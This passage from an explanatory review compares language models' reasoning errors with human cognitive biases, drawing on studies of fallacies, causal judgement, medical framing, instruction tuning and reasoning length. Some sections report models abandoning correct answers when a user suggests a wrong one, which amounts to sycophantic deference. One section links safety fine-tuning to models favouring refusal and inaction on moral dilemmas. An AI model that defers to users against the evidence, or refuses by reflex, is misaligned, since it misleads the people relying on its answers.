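| Compass directions, nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

The order is almost the same in both columns. Each kind of problem came in two forms, one asking for the outcome and one for the cause, which makes 22 groups. Across these groups, people's average accuracy and Gemma's average log odds correlated at 0.89. Gemma matched people better than any other model did, although it was right only 61% of the time.

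If a person and a model each fail six of 20 problems of one kind, their averages are the same even if they never fail the same problem. Within each group of problems, people's and Gemma's results matched only moderately. In a further set of 96 problems, where only an object changed, the correlation was 0.40. Squaring this correlation and the one for group averages suggests that Gemma's answers account for about 79% of the variation between group averages but only 16% of the variation between problems in the further set.

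Part of the drop may be noise. Each person answered 55 of the 433 problems, so only about 18 people saw each one. If 71% of people would get a problem right, the measured figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. That would weaken the problem-by-problem correlation even if a model matched people perfectly.

Changing one word could greatly change people's answers. When coffee was on the table, 79% expected it to get colder, but fewer than 1% expected this of stew. People probably assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew and would move it there, since it is unlikely that almost everyone thinks a stove heats whatever is on the table. That assumption is less natural for a cup of coffee. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. If people and models both made this assumption, they shared knowledge about stew but perhaps not a fault in reasoning.

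The wrong answers were not just careless slips. When a second group saw some questions twice, accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and some participants defended their wrong answers in writing. Studdiford and Lupyan report that getting a question wrong once raised the odds of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84, but they also write that they repeated only questions that participants had answered wrongly, which leaves the comparison unclear. Even consistent wrong answers may not be errors of reasoning, since someone who reads a question in an unexpected way will probably read it the same way again.

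Studdiford and Lupyan explain the compass problems by the scenes the words bring to mind. When Chicago is north of Ali, a reader thinks of a map, on which turning around changes nothing. When a painting is north of Ali, the reader thinks of a room, where people seldom use compass directions. By the same reasoning, "in front of" should be easier with a painting than with a city. They say in their discussion that it was, but in their results it was easier with a city for both people and Gemma. Distant places may have made both kinds of direction easier.

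The most accurate models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and both avoided many common human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote longer reasoning on problems that people often got wrong, so it seems to have found some of the same problems difficult.

### Inside the model

A model could give the same answers as people by a different method, so Studdiford and Lupyan also examined how the models produced their answers. They studied *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. They altered each problem in two ways. Changing an object, such as "painting" to "mountain", leaves the right answer the same, while changing a direction, such as "North" to "South", gives a different right answer. For each head, they ran the model on the original problem but replaced the head's output with its output from an altered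 version. They classed the head as sensitive to content if the object change shifted the model's answer more than the direction change did, and as sensitive to abstract structure otherwise.

Next they disabled more and more heads of each type. Disabling the content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the model's match with people. Disabling the structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than disabling heads chosen at random. Studdiford and Lupyan found the same pattern overall in the 15 models they analysed. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching, in which all the details of a situation prompt a response, including those irrelevant to the right answer.

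Nobody has observed this mechanism in people. Studdiford and Lupyan infer it from the similarity of the answers, but people could reach the same answers in another way. For example, someone might understand how heat works in general but misunderstand what is happening with Ali and the stew.

Some of the models' lost similarity to people may come from general damage. Content-sensitive heads tend to come early in the network, so disabling them disturbs much of what the model computes afterwards. Disabling them also made the models less accurate. A fairer test would compare this with disabling random heads from the same layers.

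### Fallacies among the remaining errors

Richardson and colleagues studied what share of models' wrong answers were human fallacies. They generated 383 problems with a computer program based on the erotetic theory, which says that people make mistakes by settling questions too early. The program randomly altered and combined simple arguments, and kept a problem only if the theory predicted that people would draw an invalid conclusion. The researchers then asked 38 models, none newer than spring 2025, what followed from each set of premises, if anything. For each model, they calculated the share of wrong answers that were predicted fallacies.

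This share tended to be higher in more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.360. Richardson and colleagues measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Because the ratings reflect human preferences, the correlation might mean only that voters like models that reason as they do. But the share also correlated with the computation used in training, at 0.489 across the 19 models that had estimates. No people answered these 383 problems, so the study compares the models only with a theory of human reasoning.

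People commit fewer fallacies when the premises are reversed, and so did 27 of the 38 models, according to the published significance tests. Reversing the premises turned half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68% of GPT-4.5's into correct answers. It also corrected half of those by o1-mini, an early reasoning model, but judging by its test result, o1-mini had committed only two fallacies before the reversal.

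These percentages may overstate the effect of order because they cover only problems on which a model had already committed a fallacy. A model whose answers vary between attempts would get some of these right the second time by chance. Richardson and colleagues could measure how often this happens by repeating the questions in their original order.

Richardson and colleagues' main result and Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that the most accurate models match people less can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Richardson and colleagues measured what share of a model's errors were human fallacies, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan compared answers to all the problems, including those that a strong model got right and people got wrong. Suppose people typically commit a fallacy on 50 of 100 problems. A weak model gets 60 problems wrong, and 18 of those errors (30%) are the human fallacy.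 A strong model gets 20 wrong, and 10 of those (50%) are the human fallacy. The human fallacy makes up a larger share of the strong model's errors, but the strong model repeats only 10 of the 50 human mistakes, while the weak one repeats 18.

The two sets of problems also differ. In the example, the strong model makes fewer mistakes, but on the problems that Richardson and colleagues generated, more capable models were not right more often. On average, models were right 41% of the time, with individual models ranging from 19% to 92%. These problems all came from a process designed to find human fallacies, so general improvements in accuracy may help less with them than with everyday problems.

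### Models that follow the rules more closely than people

A lawn may be wet because it rained or because someone ran a sprinkler. Learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet lawn. Psychologists call this *explaining away*, and people often don't do it enough. They also tend to link causes that are independent. Before they know whether the lawn is wet, hearing that the sprinkler was on may change how likely they think rain is, even if they have been told the two are unrelated.

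*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 questions about situations with two causes and one effect. Most models treated the two causes as independent and did much more explaining away than the students, meaning that when the effect was present, learning that one cause was present made them judge the other less likely. A minority of models treated the causes as related, as people do. Adding irrelevant text to the questions made models relate the causes more often, but still less than people did without that text.

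The order of the models' answers was often close to the human order, with rank correlations of up to 0.85. This is compatible with the differences in bias because a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between answers. A model can rank the 11 probabilities almost as people do while changing its estimates much more in response to the same evidence.

Dettki and colleagues described each set of answers with a simple causal model. If both causes are equally strong, it gives

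P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m)ᵏ,

where k is the number of causes present, m is the strength of each cause, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose rain and the sprinkler each occur half the time. A strict reasoner assumes that either one always wets the lawn and that nothing else does, so m is 1 and b is 0. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, she is certain that it rained. If the sprinkler was on, her estimate is 50%, so explaining away lowers it by 50 points.

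Another reasoner thinks that each cause works only half the time and that the lawn has a 30% chance of getting wet in some other way. Her estimate is about 68% if the sprinkler was off and 56% if it was on, a difference of about 12 points, compared with about ten for the students. Weak explaining away can therefore be reasonable for someone who allows for unmentioned causes, such as dew or a burst pipe.

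The fitted values suggest that people allow for unmentioned causes and that most models stay closer to the stated rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost exactly like the strict reasoner. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, which may explain part of the difference. But unmentioned causes of a wet lawn would not justify linking rain to the sprinkler before anyone knows about the lawn, because the two are then independent in the formula, whatever the values of m and b.

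If a limit on reasoning makes people link independent causes, most of these models do not seem to share it. The result is weaker evidence against copying, because people seldom write down probability estimates for questions like these, and the training text may contain few examples of the error. The study also covers only one arrangement of causes, and models may resemble people more closely on others.

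### Larger biases than doctors show

In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) gave GPT-4 medical cases designed to reveal ten human biases. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its replies when the case gave survival rates, but in only 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. It rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of replies if the patient later died and in none if the patient recovered. The exception was a case about a positive screening test, in which GPT-4 took account of how rare the disease was. Petrova (2025) notes in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that clinicians find this difficult.

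GPT-4's biases were generally larger than those earlier research had found in doctors. For the surgery case, Petrova gives a gap of 63 percentage points for GPT-4 and 34 for physicians. This comparison may exaggerate the difference because doctors vary. Wang and Redelmeier had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians, but according to Petrova, the clinicians' specialty, experience and other characteristics made little difference to its biases.

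Suppose 67% of doctors recommend surgery with one wording and 33% with the other. If their inclinations follow a bell curve, the wording has shifted them by 0.88 standard deviations. In a model whose replies vary half as much, a shift of the same size could produce a gap of 62 points instead of 34. GPT-4 could therefore have a much larger gap than doctors do, even if the wording affected its replies no more strongly than theirs.

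Other models and tests gave different results. Petrova reports that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no effect of wording in the surgery case, and was less likely to order a test when someone requested it, the reverse of the usual human bias. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* describes a test of six models on 1,273 medical licensing questions altered to introduce common clinical biases. GPT-4 stood out for its resilience. Wording may have had more effect in Wang and Redelmeier's cases because many of them called for a judgement, whereas an exam question has a single right answer.

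Naming a model's mistake after a human bias does not show that the two have the same cause. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* uses the term "availability bias" for overestimating the likelihood of a diagnosis that is familiar or probably overrepresented in the training data. In its example, a model diagnoses a young woman's mobile breast lump as cancer, although a harmless growth is far more common. A doctor might make the same mistake because she remembers a distressing case.

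### Errors that no person would make

Some machine errors have no obvious human counterpart. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call an error *strange* when a change that people would not notice, or would consider irrelevant, leads to an answer that they would find wildly wrong. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda in ways too small to see, and an image-recognition system labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

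Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that accuracy is an incomplete guide to whether we should believe a system. In an example they take from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a man almost always recognises pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. We would doubt his judgement even if he made fewer mistakes than other people. They suggest that machines make such errors because people and machines differ in which answers they treat as similar. A person who misidentifies an elephant might call it a hippopotamus, but a machine might call it something unrelated.

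Their examples come from image recognition and do not show how often language models make strange errors. GPT-4 came close to such an error when it decoded a sentence about a professor as Hamlet's speech. The stew problem is not an example of one, because replacing coffee with stew changed people's answers too.

The design of a test can also hide strange errors. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that a wildly wrong answer is possible only when there are many answers to choose from. Studdiford and Lupyan offered two options, so a model could not give a wrong answer that people never considered. Richardson and colleagues let models answer freely, but their main measure groups together all wrong answers that the theory did not predict, from near misses to nonsense. These studies can therefore show that models make human-like errors, but they are poor tests of whether models also make strange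 ones.

### Which errors match

The table compares the errors by kind, by how often or how strongly they occur, and by whether people and models fail on the same problems.

| Error | Kind | Size | Individual problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an argument by its conclusion | Same | Similar | Partial match |
| Four-card problem | Familiar rules help both | Large models usually do better than people | Different wrong cards, though this depends on scoring |
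| Everyday cause and direction problems | Same in many models | The strongest models make fewer errors | Moderate match, much closer for group averages |
| Fallacies that the erotetic theory predicts | Same, according to the theory | No human figures for these problems | No human answers to compare |
| Linking independent causes | Absent in most models | Smaller in models | No item-by-item result for this bias |
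| Effect of wording on medical advice | Same in GPT-4, absent in Gemini 1.0 Pro for surgery | Larger gap in GPT-4 | Not tested |

Models' errors most resemble people's when both can draw on the same knowledge of what usually happens, such as why someone would turn on a stove when there is stew to heat. The resemblance is weaker when the answer depends on an arbitrary rule or on keeping probabilities consistent. A model could learn what people do with stew from accurate recipes, so it could give the same wrong answer as people without having read that answer in its training text.

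## Experiments that change a suspected cause

### Before and after instruction tuning

The training stage is the easiest suspected cause to vary, because many developers release both a base model and the assistant they built from it. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared such pairs on three biases found in people. One was the *certainty effect*, an extra preference for outcomes that carry no risk. In one version of the test, a model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In another, it chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The second version multiplies both chances by four, which shouldn't change anyone's preference under the standard theory of rational choice. But many people who prefer the $4,000 gamble in the first version switch to the certain $3,000 in the second.

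The bias score is the share of answers that choose the $3,000 option in the second version minus the share that choose it in the first. A score of 1 means that the model always switches, and a score of 0 means that certainty makes no difference. The table also gives scores for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Model family | Certainty effect, before and after tuning | Belief bias on valid arguments | Belief bias on invalid arguments |
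|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

All nine scores rose, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The later T5 and Mistral models had only instruction tuning. The later GPT-3 model also had reinforcement learning from human preferences, and OpenAI may have made other changes that it did not publish.

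A base model can score zero because its answers don't depend on the content of the options, so a low score doesn't prove that tuning creates the biases. In tests of a third bias, GPT-3's base model chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. A model that always picks the last option, or picks at random, shows no certainty effect, whatever the money or the odds. Itzhak and colleagues tried to help the base models by first showing them unrelated examples in the same format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. Most of the scores stayed low, but the certainty effect in Mistral's base model rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about as high as the tuned version had scored without examples. For that bias in that model, tuning may have taught little more than how to answer the question.

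The belief-bias results suggest the same thing. Within the GPT-3 family, the models that judged arguments more accurately also had more belief bias. A model has to be able to judge arguments before a believable conclusion can mislead it. The relationship did not hold for GPT-4, which was right 84% of the time and had less belief bias than the tuned GPT-3 models.

Even when tuning creates a bias, comparing the model before and after tuning cannot show how. The model may have copied the bias from instruction data, which often include answers that people wrote. Or tuning may have produced the bias without any biased examples, which is the training account's explanation.

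### Swapping the instruction data

In a follow-up study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky separated the influence of the base model from that of the instruction data. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instruction data. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan combines more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which fix chance features of training such as the order of the examples. They then scored all 12 models on 32 biases, 30 of which came from a benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) present in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*.

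The framing effect, in which a choice depends on how the same facts are described, illustrates the design. OLMo's score for this effect averaged 0.52 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.47 after training on Flan, while T5's averaged 0.13 and 0.11, respectively. Changing the base model therefore shifted the score by 0.36 to 0.39, compared with 0.05 or less for changing the instruction data.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as its coordinates in a space with 32 dimensions and measured the distances between models. They then calculated a *silhouette score* for two ways of grouping the models. For each model, this score is

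(b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

where a is its average distance to the other models in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Grouping the models by base model gave an average of 0.104, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028. Random groups averaged 0.014. Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance.

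The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. Two models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer than two with different bases (1.183 against 1.327). For instruction data, the difference was about 4%. When the researchers used separate scores for each scenario, around 6,000 per model, the results for the two groupings were closer to each other, at 0.066 and 0.034, and both were statistically significant.

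Chance in training accounts for some of the remaining variation. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same data with different random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Three copies of T5 scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns. Researchers who trained only one copy of each model could have reported either a human-like bias or its opposite.

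The framing result is also less solid than it looks, because the large gap between the base models did not appear in the original assistants, which other developers had trained in full. Those assistants scored 0.35 (OLMo) and 0.44 (T5). To save computation, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. This lighter training might leave more of the base model's behaviour in place and so exaggerate its influence. But the main conclusion did not depend on this method. Six fully trained assistants built from Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped better by base model than by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014 respectively.

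"Pretraining" combines several suspected causes. T5 and OLMo differ in their training text, network design and objective. T5 learned to fill gaps in passages, while OLMo learned to predict what comes next. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, so design is a less likely explanation for the second result. All four base models learned mostly from human text, so comparing them can't show what would happen without it.

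Another limit, which adding more models would not remove, is that distances depend only on how models differ. If every model had a human-like bias of 0.4, that bias would add nothing to any distance. The study can explain why OLMo and T5 have different biases, but copying and the shared-constraint account are meant to explain what models have in common with people. To test those accounts, researchers would have to pretrain the same network on different collections of text, which Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky considered but judged too expensive.

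They suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden bias, which tuning then brings out. For the three biases they measured in the base models themselves, all six scores were between −0.03 and 0.09. These scores are weak evidence either way, because the base models performed close to chance on a standard set of four-option exam questions. OLMo answered 28.6% correctly and T5 23.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

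### How little tuning a bias needs

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, counted how often a model changed a correct answer because of a cue, which is an addition to the prompt that points to a wrong answer without giving evidence for it. One cue was a statement such as "I think the answer is B." Others were a false record of the model's own earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example with the wrong answer marked as right.

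In chat format, tuning seemed to make four of the six models more likely to follow cues. But four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers that a cue could change. When the researchers used plain text, which base models and assistants can both process, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it. In that format, tuning made cue-following significantly less common in four of the six models and more common in one.

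By contrast, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow cues. In one model family, the base model gave up 5.3% of the answers it knew, compared with 57.7% for the instruction-tuned model. Question format could explain much of this disagreement, because the same base model can look immune to cues in one format and susceptible in another.

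Gupta and colleagues then trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, this model followed cues at least as often as one that other researchers had trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of code had a similar effect. Even without this training, the base model changed 46% of its correct answers when eight ordinary exchanges were placed before the question. When the same eight texts appeared without labels for the user and the assistant, it changed none.

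Nobody in the 200 examples gives in to a cue, so the model can't have copied the habit from them. It must already have had the habit after pretraining, and the examples led it to use the habit in a new format. It is less clear how the habit first arose. People often defer to answers that others have stated, and the model could have copied this from their writing. But an answer mentioned in a passage also helps predict the words that follow, so the prediction objective could favour the habit even if no writer deferred to other people's answers.

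Later rewards can strengthen the habit. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and cues had a larger effect after that stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. Raters' preference for agreement cannot directly explain the increase, because the final stage rewards answers that pass a test. To look for a cause inside the network, they ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. These patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each version's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's.

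The training recipe matters as well as the training stage. Meta's own assistant was built from the same Llama base model as one of these pipelines, but a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's assistant.

The wording of a test can change which stage seems responsible. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. One model answered "Monarch" all 30 times. The researchers then put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a strong preference "deep" if it persisted after this change and "shallow" if it did not.

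In the open model Olmo 3 7B, deep preferences affected 9.8% of the questions after pretraining and 12.6% after all the later stages, while shallow preferences rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Researchers who tested only one wording would therefore attribute most of the final model's preferences to post-training, while those who counted only preferences robust to rewording would attribute most of them to pretraining. These preferences are not reasoning errors, because no choice of butterfly is wrong. But studies of reasoning errors could also disagree about the errors' origin if some test a single wording and others count only errors that persist across wordings.

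### Biases that are stronger than people's

When models and people share a bias but differ in its strength, that difference can also help to identify a cause. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People tend to judge harm from doing something as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. This is called *omission bias*. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the participants did.

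Copying can make a model's bias stronger than the bias in the text if the model always gives the most common answer. The chess model described earlier did this with its players' moves. People who write moral advice may also be more cautious than people who answer surveys.

A second finding is harder to explain by copying. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to a moral dilemma, so its advice could change when the researchers reworded the question without changing the action. People did not have this tendency. A more plausible source is the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot careful about endorsing harmful acts, because it could favour both refusal and inaction. If so, post-training can add to a bias that people share and also create one that they lack. That would limit how far the result from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* extends, because that study varied only instruction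 data and did not test preference training or reinforcement learning.

### Learners without human text

The copying account's clearest prediction is that an error should not appear in a learner that has never encountered it in text. Image-recognition systems provide one test, and Wang, Thai and Moore found them to be overconfident. People supplied the training labels, but a label such as "dog" does not record how sure the person was, so these systems had no written overconfidence to copy.

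One possible cause of overconfidence is the way training scores image-labelling systems. Under the usual penalty, a system receives 0.11 for giving the correct label a probability of 90%, and 0.01 for giving it 99%. Training therefore keeps raising the system's confidence on images it already labels correctly. This does no harm on familiar images, but the system may be just as confident about new images, which it labels less accurately. The overconfidence would then result partly from the training penalty and partly from learning from a finite number of examples, a limit that people also face.

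The past-tense network of 1986 is a second case. It was trained only on correct verbs but still over-applied the "-ed" rule, as children do, though perhaps for a different reason.

Both cases show that errors of these broad kinds can occur without copying. Copying may still contribute to the errors of language models, which learn from text full of confident statements. The cases are also of little help in understanding claims that over-generalise, since neither system states conclusions from evidence.

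Researchers could test that error with an artificial language. They could generate records of imaginary experiments, write summaries that are exactly as broad as each record allows, and train a small network only on these records and summaries. If the network then wrote summaries of new records that were broader than the records allowed, it could not have copied the error from its training text. Researchers could also test the copying account by making a fixed share of the training summaries too broad and checking whether the network's summaries broadened in proportion.

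### More time to think

If people and models make an error because both have limited computation, giving a model more computation should reduce the error. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and with some, users can limit its length. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used this to test six biases in seven models, with 30 scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues.

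Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), and turned reasoning off where possible. The models often did not follow these settings. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 used more than 1,000 even when told not to reason, and often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore related each model's biases to the reasoning it actually did.

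No model's biases became reliably smaller as it reasoned more. On average, the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher for bias, on a scale from 0 to 1, than comparable models that did not reason, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Anchoring was the only bias that reliably went in the same direction as in humans. It appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.163, and longer reasoning did not weaken it. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that anchoring saves effort, since longer reasoning should then move a model further from the anchor. It is less of a problem for the theory that anchoring comes from processing information in sequence, because the reasoning still comes after the anchor.

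The models may also have treated the anchor as information. In an example from the same benchmark, a manager deciding how much testing equipment to assign to a new procedure is first asked, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" A reader could reasonably take the question as a hint that 74% is a realistic amount. If the anchoring effect came from such an inference, more thought would not remove it.

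The results for the other biases are evidence against the simplest versions of both the copying and shared-constraints explanations. Changes of wording reliably moved the models in the opposite direction to people, with an average framing effect of −0.336. Three other biases also ran opposite to people's in all seven models, but Kraishan could not establish these reversals with only five scenarios for each bias. Malberg and colleagues had reported human-like biases across an earlier group of models. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training may have pushed newer models past neutrality, but did not test this, and the two studies also scored answers differently.

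Dettki and colleagues found that reasoning had clearer effects on judgments about two causes and one effect. When they asked models to think step by step, the models that had resembled people least ranked the probabilities more as people do. But in many models this also strengthened explaining away, which was already stronger than in people, so they became less human-like on that measure.

Their experiment with irrelevant text more directly supports a limit on computation as the cause. The added text weakened explaining away in many models, moving them towards the human error, and step-by-step reasoning largely reversed this. Models given irrelevant text and distracted people might therefore make this mistake for a similar reason. To test that, researchers would have to distract people too and then give them more time.

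### A game that separates two kinds of mistake

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, designed a game that shows which part of a decision improves with thought. A player sees four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while each of the others is red half the time. The player presses buttons for two to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the one that favours red.

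Bayes' rule gives the best final answer. Each red light multiplies the odds in favour of its button by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), and each green light multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1 / 0.5). Suppose button A has shown red, red and green, B has shown red twice, and nobody has pressed C or D. Their relative weights are

- A: 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.648
- B: 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24
- C and D: 1 each

These add up to 5.888, so the probability that B is the special button is 3.24 / 5.888, or 55%. A is now less likely to be special than the buttons nobody has pressed.

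A player can lose by collecting poor evidence or by drawing the wrong conclusion from it. To measure these losses separately, the researchers kept the evidence each player had collected but replaced the final answer with the best one by Bayes' rule. Any improvement was the player's loss from poor inference. They measured the loss from poor evidence by comparing this corrected player with a program trained to choose buttons well.

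The 50 participants named the right button about 61% of the time, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. The top quarter of participants scored about seven points higher. Longer reasoning greatly improved the models' inferences, and some models became better at inference than people. It improved their choice of buttons much less, and skilled people remained clearly better at choosing.

The researchers also fitted a mathematical description of how each player remembered evidence. Some models gave too much weight to recent lights and others to early ones. In one game, a small OpenAI model continued to favour button C after the evidence had shifted to A. With more reasoning, it followed the evidence. People can also give too much weight to early evidence, so these results support the idea that limited computation can cause this error in models.

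These results are weaker support for the claim in the paper's title. Skilled people play this game fairly well, so almost anything that makes a poor model more accurate will also make it more like them. A calculator gets the same sums as a good accountant, but that doesn't show that they add in the same way. To show that reasoning makes a model think like people, the researchers would need cases where reasoning makes the model start making a mistake that people make.

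Some of the models Guiomar and colleagues tested had received extra training on records of human choices in many psychology experiments. These models, which did not reason before answering, resembled people less in this game than the leading reasoning models did. Learning to copy human choices in other tasks did not give them a human strategy in a new one.

Reasoning helped in this game and in the causal judgments, where calculation can lead to a better answer. It did not help with anchoring, perhaps because the question included no instruction to ignore the first number. Limited computation may therefore explain why models handle evidence badly, but not why they respond to cues that also sway people.

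### Do different errors change together?

The experiments on cues provide the strongest evidence that several errors in one model share a cause. Gupta and colleagues identified eight attention heads that were important when a model gave up a right answer. They then replaced the output of these heads with what the same heads produce when the prompt contains no cue. In each of three models, this restored between 69% and 92% of the answers that the four kinds of cue had changed. Doing the same with eight randomly chosen heads restored at most 8%.

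In two models, the researchers left out one kind of cue when they selected the heads, and intervening on the chosen heads still restored 60% to 98% of the answers that cue had changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause. But the four errors are similar, since each begins with a hint towards one option, and the heads played only a modest part in the model's tendency to agree with users outside multiple-choice tests.

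Biases that are less alike do not seem to rise and fall together. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, the retrained OLMo models had a stronger framing effect than the T5 models but less anchoring. Their anchoring averaged 0.04 and 0.08 for the two sets of instruction data, against 0.15 and 0.18 for T5. In *Instructed to Bias*, GPT-4 had a smaller certainty effect than the latest GPT-3.5 model (0.20 against 0.43) but was more susceptible to a *decoy*, an inferior third product that makes a more expensive one look better (0.38 against 0.00). Kraishan's models were anchored like people, but their framing effects were in the opposite direction to people's.

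A general tendency to reason like people would probably raise all of these biases. The results fit several separate causes better, although a single cause can push two errors in opposite directions, as in Moore and Healy's theory.

A broader test would need data like those of Malberg and colleagues, who measured 30 biases in each of 20 models. It would also have to allow for chance, because 30 biases form 435 pairs, and about 22 of those would appear correlated at the usual 5% significance level even if all the biases were unrelated. Models from the same developer also share data and methods, so the 20 models provide fewer than 20 independent cases.

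The main studies of overconfidence and over-generalisation in models measured the two errors separately. Michael and colleagues asked models for their confidence, while Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries. Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did fairly well in each, with a small hard-easy effect and no significant tendency to over-generalise. One model is not enough to show that the two errors are correlated, and good results on both tests could reflect Anthropic's training methods in general.

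A better test would change a known cause of one of the errors. Leng and colleagues lowered calibration error by correcting a reward model that had favoured high confidence scores. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the original rewards and one with the corrected ones, and have both summarize the same medical trials. If the second copy kept more of the trials' limits, and still stated broad conclusions where the evidence supported them, the reward for confidence would be a cause of both calibration error and over-generalisation. If its calibration improved but its summaries were as broad as the first copy's, over-generalisation in that model would need another explanation.
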